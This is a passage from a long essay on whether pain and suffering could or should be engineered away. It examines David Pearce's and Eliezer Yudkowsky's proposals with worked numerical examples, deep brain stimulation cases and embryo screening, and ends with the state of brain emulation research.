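There is a simple mathematical reason to think that pleasure could do the work of pain. If a mind chooses by comparing how good its options are, adding the same amount to each of them makes no difference to the comparison. These invented numbers illustrate the idea:

| Experience | Value now | Value after adding 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Burn | −100 | 10 |
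| Sprain | −60 | 50 |
| Dull evening | −5 | 105 |
| Good meal | 10 | 120 |

The burn is still the worst option and the meal is still the best. The mind takes the same risks as before. Suppose it can spend a dull evening at home or go to a restaurant, where it has an 80% chance of a good meal and a 20% chance of a burn. Before the change, the restaurant is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12 on average, which is worse than the −5 for staying home. After the change, the restaurant is worth 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 10 = 98, which is worse than the 105 for staying home. The mind stays home both times, and the difference is 7 both times. The same holds for any gamble, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the average therefore rises by 110.

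Pearce's illustration also stretches the scale. He puts the present human range at −10 to +10 and imagines an engineered range of +70 to +100. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to multiply every value by 1.5 and add 85. This also leaves every choice the same, much as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

The argument fails when one of the options is to feel nothing. An unconscious person has no experience to improve, so unconsciousness presumably stays at 0. Before the change, the mind would rather be unconscious than burned, because 0 is better than −100. Afterwards the burn is worth 10, so the mind would rather be burned. It might refuse a general anaesthetic because being cut open felt better than feeling nothing, and it would rather lie awake with a sprained ankle than sleep.

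The mind would also become more cautious about anything that might make it unconscious. Suppose the danger at the restaurant is a 20% chance of fainting before the food arrives. Before the change, going out is worth 8 on average and staying at home is worth −5, so the mind goes out. After the change, going out is worth 96 on average and staying at home is worth 105, so it stays at home.

Some of these changes might be harmless. The mind wouldn't suffer during the operation, and it isn't obviously a mistake to love being awake. But the mind would behave differently than before, and a designer would have to check every choice involving sleep, anaesthesia or death. If the designer removed only the worst pain and left a burn at −20, the reversal wouldn't happen, because the mind would still rather be unconscious than burned.

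The designer could instead make the mind choose as if unconsciousness were worth 110. The mind would then accept the anaesthetic, but it would also want to be rid of a burn that supposedly felt good, even if it got nothing better in return. On Brady's account, wanting a sensation gone makes it unpleasant, so the burn might be unpleasant. Pearce could reject this account and say that how good an experience feels is separate from whether anyone wants it to end. People do leave parties they are enjoying, but usually because they want to sleep or have to work the next day, not because they want the enjoyment to stop.

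### Whether happiness needs contrast

Many people think that nobody could be happy without having been unhappy. In an essay for the magazine *Tribune* in 1943, George Orwell suggested that people may be unable to describe or even imagine happiness except by contrast. He gave the example of the Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, whose happiness is convincing because they are poor and Christmas comes only once a year.

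Pearce replies that some people have been depressed or in pain all their lives, and it would be cruel to tell them they aren't really suffering because they have no happiness to compare it with. If misery doesn't need contrast, perhaps happiness doesn't either, though the two could work differently. His other reply is better because it gives people the contrast they ask for. The difference between +70 and +100 is larger than the whole present range, so the Cratchits could still look forward to Christmas, and the rest of their December would be much more pleasant.

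Orwell's point about imagination is harder to answer. Pearce accepts that the happy descendants he envisions might be unable to imagine suffering. He compares them to people with Anton's syndrome, who go blind through brain damage without realizing it and, as he describes it, lose the idea of sight. He thinks this ignorance would be good for them. But he also thinks people should keep even dreadful memories accessible as long as anyone might repeat the events, and that these descendants should look for suffering elsewhere in the universe and end it.

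These aims conflict, because rescuers who had never felt bad would probably underestimate suffering even more than the patients born without pain did. Pearce could reply that the rescuers would know which physical processes produce suffering and could look for those. That might help them find suffering, but they would still have to trust earlier generations about why it mattered.

### Whether people would get used to it

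Another objection is that people judge how they feel by what they are used to, so someone who normally lived at +100 would find +70 unbearable.

People get used to many changes in their circumstances. In 1978, Philip Brickman and his colleagues reported that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people in a comparison group, and took less pleasure in ordinary activities such as eating breakfast. That study was small and did not follow anyone over time. A much larger Swedish study, published by Erik Lindqvist and his colleagues in 2020, found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their happiness was smaller.

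Pearce takes such adaptation as an argument for his proposal. If new circumstances seldom improve mood for long, people who want lasting happiness will have to change their biology. Research on twins gives him some support, since it suggests that genes influence the hedonic baseline. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen reported that identical twins were much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins. They estimated that genes account for about 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of their well-being. But this estimate applies to existing differences between people, and doesn't show how high anyone's baseline could go.

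The objection also implies that someone who has been depressed for thirty years feels fine on an average day, because it assumes people judge their feelings only by their own normal level. Depressed people plainly don't feel fine, so hedonic zero depends on more than what a person is used to.

Pearce also mentions patients at an American tuberculosis hospital in the early 1950s who took a drug called iproniazid. After a few weeks, many became exceptionally happy, and they didn't need increasing doses to stay that way. He doubts that they were just pleased to be recovering, but this is hard to confirm without a comparison group. Even so, the patients were far less happy than someone would be whose worst day was better than anyone's best day now. Nobody has lived at that level, so the objection could still turn out to be right.

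### Whether contentment dulls effort and judgement

Pearce argues that whether happy people would stop trying depends on the kind of happiness. Heroin makes people drowsy and satisfied, but he expects his descendants to have more active dopamine systems, which would make them want to do more. He adds that depressed people tend to give up, while mildly manic people often work with great energy.

The invented numbers partly support Pearce. A mind gains 15 by swapping a dull evening for a good meal whether it starts at −5 or at 105, so it has the same reason to make the effort. But mania is an awkward model for good judgement because, as Pearce notes, it can bring grandiose ideas and reckless spending. He also predicts that scientists will welcome criticism ecstatically, but a scientist who enjoys hearing that she is wrong must still mind the mistake enough to fix it.

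Pearce's more important concession is that certain acts of judgement or self-examination might require real unpleasantness, although he usually assumes that something else could perform any useful function of a bad feeling. If they do require it, people who value those abilities more than an end to suffering would have a reason to reject his proposal.

The proposal might also do less for self-examination than it seems to. Glück thinks people avoid examining their own part in a quarrel because it hurts, which suggests that a mother who couldn't be hurt would find it easier. But if her choices stay the same when every experience improves by the same amount, she will avoid examining her part as much as before. She might have to choose between thinking "I was unfair to my daughter" at +75 and thinking about her holiday at +100. To make her more honest with herself, a designer would have to narrow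 that gap as well as raise her baseline.

### Whether people would love less deeply

Pearce considers the objection that if a friend suffered a terrible physical accident and you remained ecstatic, your love for her would seem shallow. He replies that she would be happy too, though less happy than before, and that you would work tirelessly to restore her to full happiness. You would show your love in what you did for her, and with stronger motivation you might do more than people manage now.

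This works less well for a death. A widow can't restore her dead husband's well-being. She might fall from +100 to +70, treasure her memories of him and visit other widows, who would also be at +70 and would hardly need comfort. Pearce suggests that people could keep bittersweet moods such as nostalgia, with the unpleasant part removed and the rest strengthened. That is plausible for nostalgia about a childhood song, but much less so for bereavement, where little may be left without the unpleasant part.

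Pearce also doubts that suffering deepens people. Someone who lost his legs twenty years ago may say the accident made him a great artist, but Pearce thinks nobody would accept twenty years of suffering in advance for the same result. The research on perceived growth gives him some reason to distrust what people say in hindsight. But their refusal would also be weak evidence, because someone who has never painted may not know what he would be turning down.

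Pearce asks people who remain doubtful to imagine humans meeting an alien civilization that has ended suffering. Hardly anyone would urge the aliens to bring it back. Like Kolber's story about Dearth, this thought experiment is a good way to expose a bias towards whatever people are used to. But it doesn't show that the aliens have lost nothing, since there are many good things that it would be wrong to force on anyone if they required agony.

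Pearce is a negative utilitarian who holds that preventing experience below hedonic zero is all that matters morally, so he has nothing to weigh against the end of suffering. He insists that people can support his proposal without sharing this view, but the choice is harder for a widow who thinks her husband's death deserves her grief.

### A patient who asked to be happier

Some doctors have already had to decide how happy a patient should be. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) examines the ethics of inducing happiness by deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send current to a chosen part of the brain. Nautilus describes the case that prompted the paper, that of a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Stimulating his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, had eased his symptoms. When his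 stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he felt an almost uncontrollable ecstasy, and his anxiety came back. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also save the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because, although he felt fine, he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks.

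Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that his mood needed room to rise and fall so that he could enjoy good events. Synofzik and his co-authors added that doctors don't have to go beyond an established therapeutic level just because a patient asks, just as they don't let patients set their own pacemakers. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier, but they objected that there was too little evidence of benefit, a risk of severe harm, including mania, and a high cost. According to Nautilus, the operation and hospital care cost $50,000 to $100,000, plus $20,000 for the device.

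The pacemaker comparison is weak because, as Nautilus points out, few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The point about good events is stronger, because a man who already rates his well-being at 10 out of 10 can't give a higher rating when his daughter is born. Pearce's proposal avoids this problem only if it raises the top of the range as well as the bottom, and a stronger current may not do that. Nobody ran the test that matters most for Pearce, which would have been to leave the man at 4 volts for a month and see whether good news still pleased him and bad news still bothered him. The man soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

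In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer (2011) discusses a similar request from a young woman. Stimulation had not reduced her compulsions, but one setting suddenly made her very happy, and she asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave it there. He switched the device off and told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. Schermer doubts that this settles the matter, because some definitions of health include happiness. But she argues that feeling good is not the same as being well off, and thinks it unlikely that the woman's life had improved. She also asks whether a request made under the influence of stimulation is fully the patient's own.

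That question is a problem for Pearce, who predicts that nobody who had tried his kind of happiness would choose to give it up. He counts this in its favor. But he observes that people in a euphoric mania can't believe anything is wrong, because everything feels right. If a mood can make people approve of it, their approval is poor evidence that it is good for anyone. The German man's judgment is better evidence than the woman's, because he made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal and he could still remember what 4 volts was like.

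Deep brain stimulation also raises a doubt about Pearce's single scale. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating a small region called area 25, which seems to be overactive in depressed people. She told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Her patients lose their psychological pain but don't become euphoric. One went home and waited for a feeling like intoxication, which never came. Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, stimulates the reward system instead, because he thinks the central symptom of depression is an inability to feel pleasure. If both treatments work, the brain may have separate ways of removing misery and adding pleasure. A designer could then end suffering without making anyone ecstatic, or add a lot of pleasure and leave some misery in place.

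### Choosing embryos for mood

Pearce would rather change genes than implant electrodes. In his discussion with Joy, he concedes that routine gene therapy for mood is decades away at best. He also regrets that embryo editing stalled after the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. For now, prospective parents can only choose among the embryos they have. Couples undergoing IVF can pay a company to test the DNA of several embryos and calculate polygenic scores. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate how likely each embryo is to develop a condition or trait.

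In September 2025, Pearce and Raal noted that American companies had begun to offer embryo screening for IQ, but that none yet screened for pain thresholds or hedonic tone, meaning how good a person generally feels. Some companies do report the risk of psychiatric disorders. But a depression score estimates the chance of developing the illness, and someone who never becomes depressed may still have an ordinary hedonic tone.

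To estimate roughly how much such a score could achieve, suppose that it explains 5% of the variation in people's susceptibility to depression, that 15% of people become depressed at some point, and that a couple at average risk has five embryos to choose from.

1. The variance in polygenic scores among siblings is about half that in the general population. Among the five embryos, the part of susceptibility that the score captures therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.05 ÷ 2), or about 0.16.
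2. The best of five embryos is typically 1.16 standard deviations better than their average.
3. Choosing it therefore lowers the child's expected susceptibility by about 0.16 × 1.16, or 0.18 standard deviations.
4. The child's risk of depression falls from 15% to about 11%.

A company could truthfully advertise this as cutting the risk by a quarter. It also means that about 25 couples would have to choose embryos by this method for one child to avoid depression. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the best-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth, and polygenic scores often predict less well among siblings or for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants.

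Nobody has shown that choosing embryos in this way prevents depression. The first known baby whose parents used polygenic scores was born in 2020, so the oldest of these children are about six in 2026. Researchers will have to wait decades to compare the children's adult moods with other people's, and will need a very large sample to detect a difference of four percentage points.

Selecting embryos for low anxiety has the same limits. It might also carry a small risk along with the benefit, given the accidental deaths among less anxious British teenagers. Parents could not tell from an anxiety score whether they were removing useless worry or useful caution.

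Pearce calls embryo selection "a painfully slow road to paradise". It is limited to combinations of genes that the parents already carry, and people with those genes have always been able to suffer. Preventing people from ever falling below hedonic zero would require building an emotional system that no human is known to have had.

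## Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to remove only intolerable pain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, thinks Pearce is probably right that engineers could end suffering, but is less sure that they should. In *Serious Stories* (2009), he suggests removing only the pain that destroys people and keeping the pain of burnt fingers, remorse and heartbreak.

### Why stories need pain

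Yudkowsky starts with fiction. Authors learn from writing manuals that stories need conflict, and the novelist Orson Scott Card says more bluntly that stories are about people's pain. As a child, Yudkowsky couldn't write fiction because he made everything go well for his characters. The stories he now admires most, from the *Iliad* to *The Godfather*, all seem tragic to him, and he can hardly bear to read authors who have stopped hurting their characters.

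This would be a reason to keep pain if a good life were like a good story, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it is. Few people feel their lives are emptier because no one has tried to kill them. Still, he wonders whether a life in which everything went right would grate on people as such a story does. Perhaps stories and lives need only striving, which doesn't have to hurt, or perhaps engineers could remove the grating feeling too.

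He also suspects that great stories are tragic because pain can be much stronger than pleasure. A novice can cause intense pain with one kick, while an expert lover might take hours to produce an equally strong pleasure. Writers have to exaggerate to affect a reader, and happiness may be too weak to exaggerate. If engineers made pleasure as intense and varied as pain, even fiction might not need sorrow. But Yudkowsky asks whether people would do anything to prolong such pleasure, just as torture victims will do anything to stop their pain. The case of the American woman who spent her days pressing a button suggests that they might.

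### The path of courage

Yudkowsky departs from Pearce here and describes what he calls "the path of courage". People would keep the pain that warns them not to put a finger in the fire, and the pain of realizing that they shouldn't have put a friend's finger there. They would either lose the kind that "grinds down and destroys a mind" or have their minds re-engineered to be harder to damage. People would still break their legs and have their hearts broken, but drudgery would not wear anyone down until they considered suicide. He thinks stronger, less exhausted people would find the remaining pain much less frightening.

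In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of the series that includes this essay, Yudkowsky says mistakes should have proportionate penalties. Touching a hot stove might cause a painful blister, but looking away for two seconds would not put anyone in a wheelchair for life. This example concerns injury more than pain, so the proposal combines a safer world, weaker pain and tougher minds. He would presumably begin with the safer world, because he advises changing people's surroundings before their minds, and making small changes to minds before large ones.

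If nothing could break a mind, someone could torture it for much longer. A designer who made minds tougher would therefore also need to limit how much pain they could feel.

Yudkowsky doesn't go as far as Pearce's proposal, mainly out of caution. He doesn't know how many large parts of human nature engineers could delete before a mind with many competing motives turned into one that merely maximized pleasure. In the comments on *Serious Stories*, a reader worried that the brain circuits that make people cry also let them sympathize with other people's tears. The patients born without pain offer limited support for this worry, since they had trouble judging some injuries but were no less empathic than other people.

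### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky admits that he may simply be afraid of a world without pain, which would be an ironic reason to choose the path of courage. Removing only intolerable pain may also appeal to him only because it is the smaller change. A child who grew up without AIDS, cancer or slavery wouldn't feel that the world had already changed enough, and might want to remove heartbreak next. *Romeo and Juliet* might come to seem like a relic. He asks whether there would then be any point in delaying the last step of removing pain altogether, and ends the essay with "I don't know."

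People might get used to the milder world and find a speck of dust in the eye as bad as torture. Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could prevent this. He has never heard of people born unable to feel pain finding too little pleasure intolerable. This is some evidence for his guess, though those people can still be lonely or bereaved.

Later generations might instead be right to go further. Each might remove the worst pain that remained and be glad of it, until nobody could feel grief or remorse. Their approval would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing, because people who had never grieved wouldn't know what was missing. But people today have never lived without grief, so their disapproval may be no better informed.

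Removing only intolerable pain first still has a practical advantage. People who know heartbreak can decide to remove it later, but anyone who has never felt it would have trouble deciding whether to bring it back. The drawback is that many more people will suffer heartbreak in the meantime.

Yudkowsky returned to the question about three weeks later in a novella, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). Aliens called the Super Happy People want to end human suffering by altering human minds. In one ending they succeed, and in the other humans stop them, but 15 billion people die as a result. A reader can prefer to keep heartbreak and still think it absurd to sacrifice that many lives for it.

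### Grief, remorse and fitting responses

Caution is a reason to go slowly, but it doesn't explain why heartbreak would be worth keeping if engineers could remove it safely. The constitutive link might. If grief is part of love, and remorse is part of seeing that one has done wrong, then removing them would also take away something good. Brady (2018) defends a view of this kind in his book *Suffering and Virtue*. His main argument, as Stonestreet, in *Suffering and Virtue*, a review of the book, sets it out, goes roughly as follows:

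1. Virtues produce correct responses to circumstances.
2. Some circumstances are inevitably bad.
3. The correct response to bad circumstances is suffering.
4. So virtuous people must suffer.
5. Virtues make life good, so suffering is part of a good life.

Brady accepts that suffering is bad in itself, but he thinks it can be part of a good relationship between a person and the world because it fits what has happened, as grief fits a death.

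A designer could weaken the second step by making disasters rarer. Stonestreet wonders whether a world where nobody ever needed compassion would be better than ours. Brady's argument gives no reason to cause disasters so that people can respond to them well. But people will presumably still lose things they love, so the third step matters more.

The Roman Stoic Seneca rejected compassion. *Is compassion a virtue* (2011) quotes his view that compassion is a kind of sorrow, and that a wise person feels no sorrow because their mind stays serene. If Seneca is right, a wise person can recognize that something terrible has happened and help without feeling bad. Nietzsche also disliked compassion, because he thought it added a second person's suffering to the first's.

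An engineered widow might recognize her loss and care about it but feel no pain. She would know that nobody can replace her husband. She would keep his letters, tell their children about him, and give up almost anything to have him back. Her grief would still have much of what people value in grief. But it is hard to imagine wanting someone back that badly, knowing that he can't return, and not feeling bad. If such a wish has to hurt, a designer can remove the pain only by weakening the wish, and the wish looks very much like love. If the wish can be strong without hurting, the case for pain rests on the intuition that a husband's death ought to hurt. Many people have that intuition, though Seneca apparently did not.

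In *Enough Suffering* (2021), the philosophers Coplan and Battaly argue that the best moral education involves no suffering. They follow Aristotle, who wanted children to learn to love good things and hate bad ones mainly through games, poetry and physical training. Brady asks in reply whether such children wouldn't grieve if a parent died. Few parents would want their child to respond to their death with only mild discomfort, but that may only show that parents like to think their children would miss them.

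Coplan and Battaly also raise a difficulty about remorse. Conscientious people want to feel remorse when they have done wrong, so they seem not to want the experience to stop, which would mean they aren't suffering by Brady's definition. Brady answers that a criminal who found his guilt unpleasant but didn't mind it would not seem repentant. A truly repentant criminal minds his guilt and, on reflection, is glad that he does. If Brady is right, remorse requires some suffering, and faint unpleasantness isn't enough.

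But other people may want the criminal to suffer because his suffering is evidence of remorse, and guilt that keeps a man awake is harder to fake than an apology. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* makes the related point that pain can redeem a wrongdoer only because it is unpleasant. Other evidence might be as convincing. If the careless driver gave up driving and spent ten years campaigning for safer crossings, the child's parents would have good reason to believe he was sorry, even if he slept well. Some parents would still want him to suffer. They may be right about remorse, or they may want revenge, and it isn't easy to tell which.

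The constitutive link is therefore a serious but not decisive reason to keep some sorrow. It also supports keeping much less than people have now, since a widow can grieve without losing the ability to look after her children.

### Nietzsche, Hick and people whom suffering crushes

Nietzsche made the bolder claim, in a passage from *Beyond Good and Evil* that Brady quotes, that the soul owes its depth and greatness to "the discipline of great suffering". He also thought that strong people seek out hardship to overcome it.

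Something must be difficult for a person to overcome it, but it doesn't have to involve suffering. When a reader of *Serious Stories* pointed out that people pay to climb Everest although it hurts, another replied that climbers probably want effort and adventure more than pain. Climbers can also usually turn back when they have had enough. Yudkowsky's proposal would still leave people plenty of difficult things to do.

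Nietzsche, however, was praising great suffering. In *Suffering and Flourishing*, the philosopher Stump similarly claims that the people who thrive most are largely, if not exclusively, people who also suffer greatly. She asks how many people with easy, upper-class lives seem like examples of flourishing that others would want to follow. But few people of any kind avoid serious suffering, so few admirable people will have avoided it either. Supporting her claim would also require counting the people who suffered greatly and did not thrive.

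Snow (2021), in *How Good is Suffering*, gives an example from the film *Cool Hand Luke*, in which the head of a prison camp tries to break a prisoner by making him dig a hole, fill it in and start again. Snow thinks suffering this arbitrary is likely to leave people apathetic, despairing or resentful, especially if they have no control over it. Her everyday example is patients with autoimmune diseases, who often can't find out how their illness will develop. Extreme suffering can also leave people too exhausted for the reflection through which they are supposed to learn from it.

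Brady agrees that meaningless suffering is more likely to undermine a person's strength, but he thinks the greatest strength may require it. He draws on John Hick, a philosopher of religion who thought that undeserved suffering makes the most valuable moral responses possible. Hick's work is a theodicy, an attempt to explain why a good God allows suffering. In his account, God made the world a place for "soul-making", where immature people can develop virtues. If God prevented every injury, people would have nothing to be brave about and nobody to rescue.

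A designer who sets the conditions of whole lives is in much the same position as Hick's God. If Hick is right, the designer should leave some danger and need in the world. But she could prevent the suffering that breaks people and still leave many chances for courage and kindness, since a broken leg is enough to give the neighbours a reason to bring dinner. Hick had to explain why God doesn't prevent such suffering. He thought soul-making continues after death, so God can finish what a ruined life left undone, but a designer can't promise anyone that. Brady doesn't have this problem because, as Stonestreet notes, he isn't offering a theodicy. Brady claims only that some suffering is necessary for virtue, so he can agree with Yudkowsky about the kind that destroys people.

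### Where "intolerable" begins

One reader of *Serious Stories* told Yudkowsky to define his terms, because people could call all pain tolerable or all of it intolerable. The complaint is fair, since the proposal depends on what "intolerable" means.

People can bear intense pain surprisingly well, so intensity alone doesn't show whether pain is intolerable. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* cites a study in which nearly a fifth of emergency patients with a high level of pain said they were not suffering. A limit on intensity would also not help people worn down by small troubles over many years, whom Yudkowsky specifically wants to help. A limit on duration would help them but could remove too much, such as the grief of a widow who misses her husband for thirty years but is never overwhelmed by it.

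Loss of control is a more promising test for intolerable pain. Another reader thought the main trouble with pain is that it's "pushy". People can learn to sleep in a ship's engine room, but they can't ignore a stubbed toe. A designer could count pain as intolerable when the person can't think about anything else for long enough to make a decision. She could test for that, and most heartbreak would count as tolerable, except perhaps on the worst nights. She would have to exempt brief pains, because it is useful for a burn to take over someone's mind for the second it takes to move a hand.

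Lasting damage fits Yudkowsky's description of broken people, but it becomes clear only afterwards, and an event that damages one person may not damage another. It would also be a bad test of intolerable pain on its own, because torture would still be intolerable if the victim recovered fully.

According to *Suffering and dying well*, the physician Eric Cassell held that people suffer when something distresses them and they see it as a threat to who they are. This helps explain why an ache feels worse to someone who thinks it might be cancer. But a widow may also feel that she no longer knows who she is without her husband, so a designer who treated every such threat as intolerable would remove the grief that Yudkowsky wants to keep.

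Somebody would have to apply whichever measure she chose. A palliative care clinician interviewed for *Shaping a knowable event or embracing a mysterious journey* asked, "Who assesses suffering?", and thought it hard for anyone else to put a value on a patient's suffering. One solution is to let everyone end any pain whenever they like. That would immediately abolish suffering in the sense used here, because nobody would have a bad experience they couldn't end by wanting to, and the widow could still grieve for as long as she chose.

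Yudkowsky has a reason to dislike this solution. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he warns that having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to use the way around. The widow might ask herself every night why she was still putting up with her grief. An automatic limit would spare her that question, but it would also take the decision away from her.

### Whether extreme suffering is a different kind of bad

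Some philosophers, including Simon Knutsson, have defended threshold views, on which some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can make up for it, although happiness can make up for milder pain. If a threshold view is right, ending torture is far more urgent than ending heartbreak, which Yudkowsky seems to assume in his proposal.

Critics object that pain can become milder in small steps. Suppose one person has a day of agony at strength 100. It would presumably be worse if five people had a day of pain at 99, and worse again if 25 people had it at 98. After 90 such steps, about 8 × 10⁶² people have a mild headache at strength 10. If every step makes things worse, the headaches together are worse than the one day of agony. So if enough happiness could make up for the headaches, it could make up for the agony too.

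To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that one of the steps didn't make things worse. They might say that one person's pain at 50 is worse than any number of people's pain at 49, which is hard to believe. They could add that the boundary is vague, or that it lies where people lose control of their minds. That makes the boundary less arbitrary, but a person who has barely lost control is not much worse off than one who has barely kept it. Knutsson has also mentioned that the value of happiness might level off and never exceed a certain total. But then happiness couldn't make up for enough headaches either, so agony would no longer be special in this respect.

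Yudkowsky himself doesn't seem to hold a threshold view, since he had earlier argued that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than putting a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, the philosopher Mathison (2018) argues instead that pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. Stubbing a toe, for example, may do more harm than an equally intense enjoyment of a song does good. This is a reason to treat pain as especially important, but it doesn't set a level below which pain should be left alone.

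A designer can set a limit without believing that it marks a deep moral boundary, just as a town can set a speed limit of 30 knowing that 31 is almost as safe. But if small pains add up, as Yudkowsky thinks, then enough broken hearts would be as bad as torture. He could justify leaving heartbreak in the world only if it did enough good, which depends largely on whether the constitutive link is real.

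### What a limit on pain does to choices

A limit on pain can also change how a mind behaves. Adding the same amount to every experience, as in the earlier illustration of Pearce's proposal, leaves most choices alone. Making only the bad experiences milder does not. Here are the same invented numbers after two simple changes:

| Experience | Value now | Nothing below −20 | Negative values divided by 5 |
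|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | −100 | −20 | −20 |
| Sprain | −60 | −20 | −12 |
| Dull evening | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Good meal | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a floor at −20, a burn feels no worse than a sprain. A mind in a burning room would have no reason to jump from a low window if it expected to sprain an ankle.

The floor also makes the mind reckless. The restaurant still offers an 80% chance of a good meal and a 20% chance of a burn. Without the floor, going there is worth −12 on average, so the mind prefers a dull evening at −5. With the floor at −20, going is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so the mind goes out. To keep it at home, the floor would have to be below −65, which would leave a great deal of pain.

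Dividing the negative values by five keeps the experiences in the right order, so the mind would jump from the window. But it would still go to the restaurant, which is again worth 4, against −1 for staying in, because the division reduces the danger but not the pleasure of the meal. If the designer divided the meal's value by five as well, the restaurant would be worth −2.4 and the mind would stay at home, but all its pleasures would be a fifth as strong. Yudkowsky would be unlikely to accept that, because he wants people to have more pleasure.

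Going out to dinner isn't necessarily a mistake. One reader suggested that people could regenerate a burnt finger, and if burns did less harm, it would make sense to risk more of them. But if only the pain had changed, a person would be risking a badly burnt hand to go out. This is a good reason to make the world safer before making pain milder.

The designer could fix this by reducing the feeling and leaving the judgement that guides choice unchanged. The burn would feel like −20 but still count as −100 when the mind decided what to do. The restaurant would be worth −12 again, and the mind would stay at home. Yudkowsky guesses that something like this is possible, where a mind feels an urge to avoid certain actions but not the intolerable quality of pain.

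Removing only intolerable pain would take more than changing a number. Brady thinks that a judgement without a bad feeling motivates people much less, so the designer would have to make judgement motivate action more strongly than evolution has. The judgement would also have to be about the damaged hand, not the sensation. Otherwise the mind would want to escape a mild feeling as desperately as people want to escape agony, and on Brady's account it might be suffering. People also learn how bad burns are partly from how much they hurt, so this mind would need another way to learn that, and a way to notice when its judgement was wrong.

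Grief raises a different problem, because a widow isn't deciding whether to lose her husband. A floor at −20 might make her grieve no more for him than for her dog, which would be a serious fault if grief ought to fit the loss. Dividing her bad feelings by five would keep them in proportion. People already differ in how strongly they feel things, and we don't usually conclude that the calmer ones love less. So although some people might say her grief would still be too weak, she might grieve as fittingly as anyone else and still be able to get her children to school.

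## Uploaded minds that can be edited and copied

Limiting pain the way Yudkowsky suggests would require adjusting a brain far more precisely than any doctor can. Uploads might make this possible, because an upload's brain would be data on a computer, and a designer could change any part of it directly. She could even try to install what grief would have taught the upload, without the grief.

The philosopher David Lewis considered this kind of shortcut in "What Experience Teaches" (1988). Nobody can learn what Vegemite tastes like from a description, so a person ordinarily has to eat some to find out. Experience teaches by changing the brain, however, and Lewis thought that extremely precise neurosurgery could in principle make exactly the same change. Someone who woke from the operation would know what Vegemite tastes like without having eaten it.

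Lewis thought this kind of knowledge consists of abilities. A person who knows the taste can remember it, imagine it, and recognize it next time. The surgeon's patient could imagine and recognize it, but she would only seem to remember it. Some philosophers object that people can know what an experience is like without these abilities. A volunteer who takes psilocybin with midazolam presumably knows what her terror is like while it lasts, even though she can't recall it the next day. Even if Lewis was wrong about abilities, surgery could still give the patient this knowledge, provided that the knowledge depends on the state of the brain.

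If he is right about surgery, Kahane's Mary could learn whatever a first pain teaches without burning her hand, and the widow could learn what grief is like without grieving. The surgeon would still need to know which change to make. The obvious way to find out what lasting changes grief would make to this widow's brain is to put a copy of her through it, but then the copy would grieve. A method that predicted the result without going through the steps might avoid this, but nobody knows whether one exists.

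### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody can upload a person yet. An upload would have to be an emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her would find the memory or report that it had none.

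Researchers have made the most progress in mapping how neurons connect. By late 2025, they had complete maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

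A map of connections doesn't show what the neurons do. Nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in the worm, and the chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond are even harder to track.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article about the demonstration, separates what scientists had measured from what they had assumed. The map of the fly's brain gave the brain model only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Another model predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits, and every neuron had the same firing threshold because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell.

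The fly's walk is weak evidence that the brain model works. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that his fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

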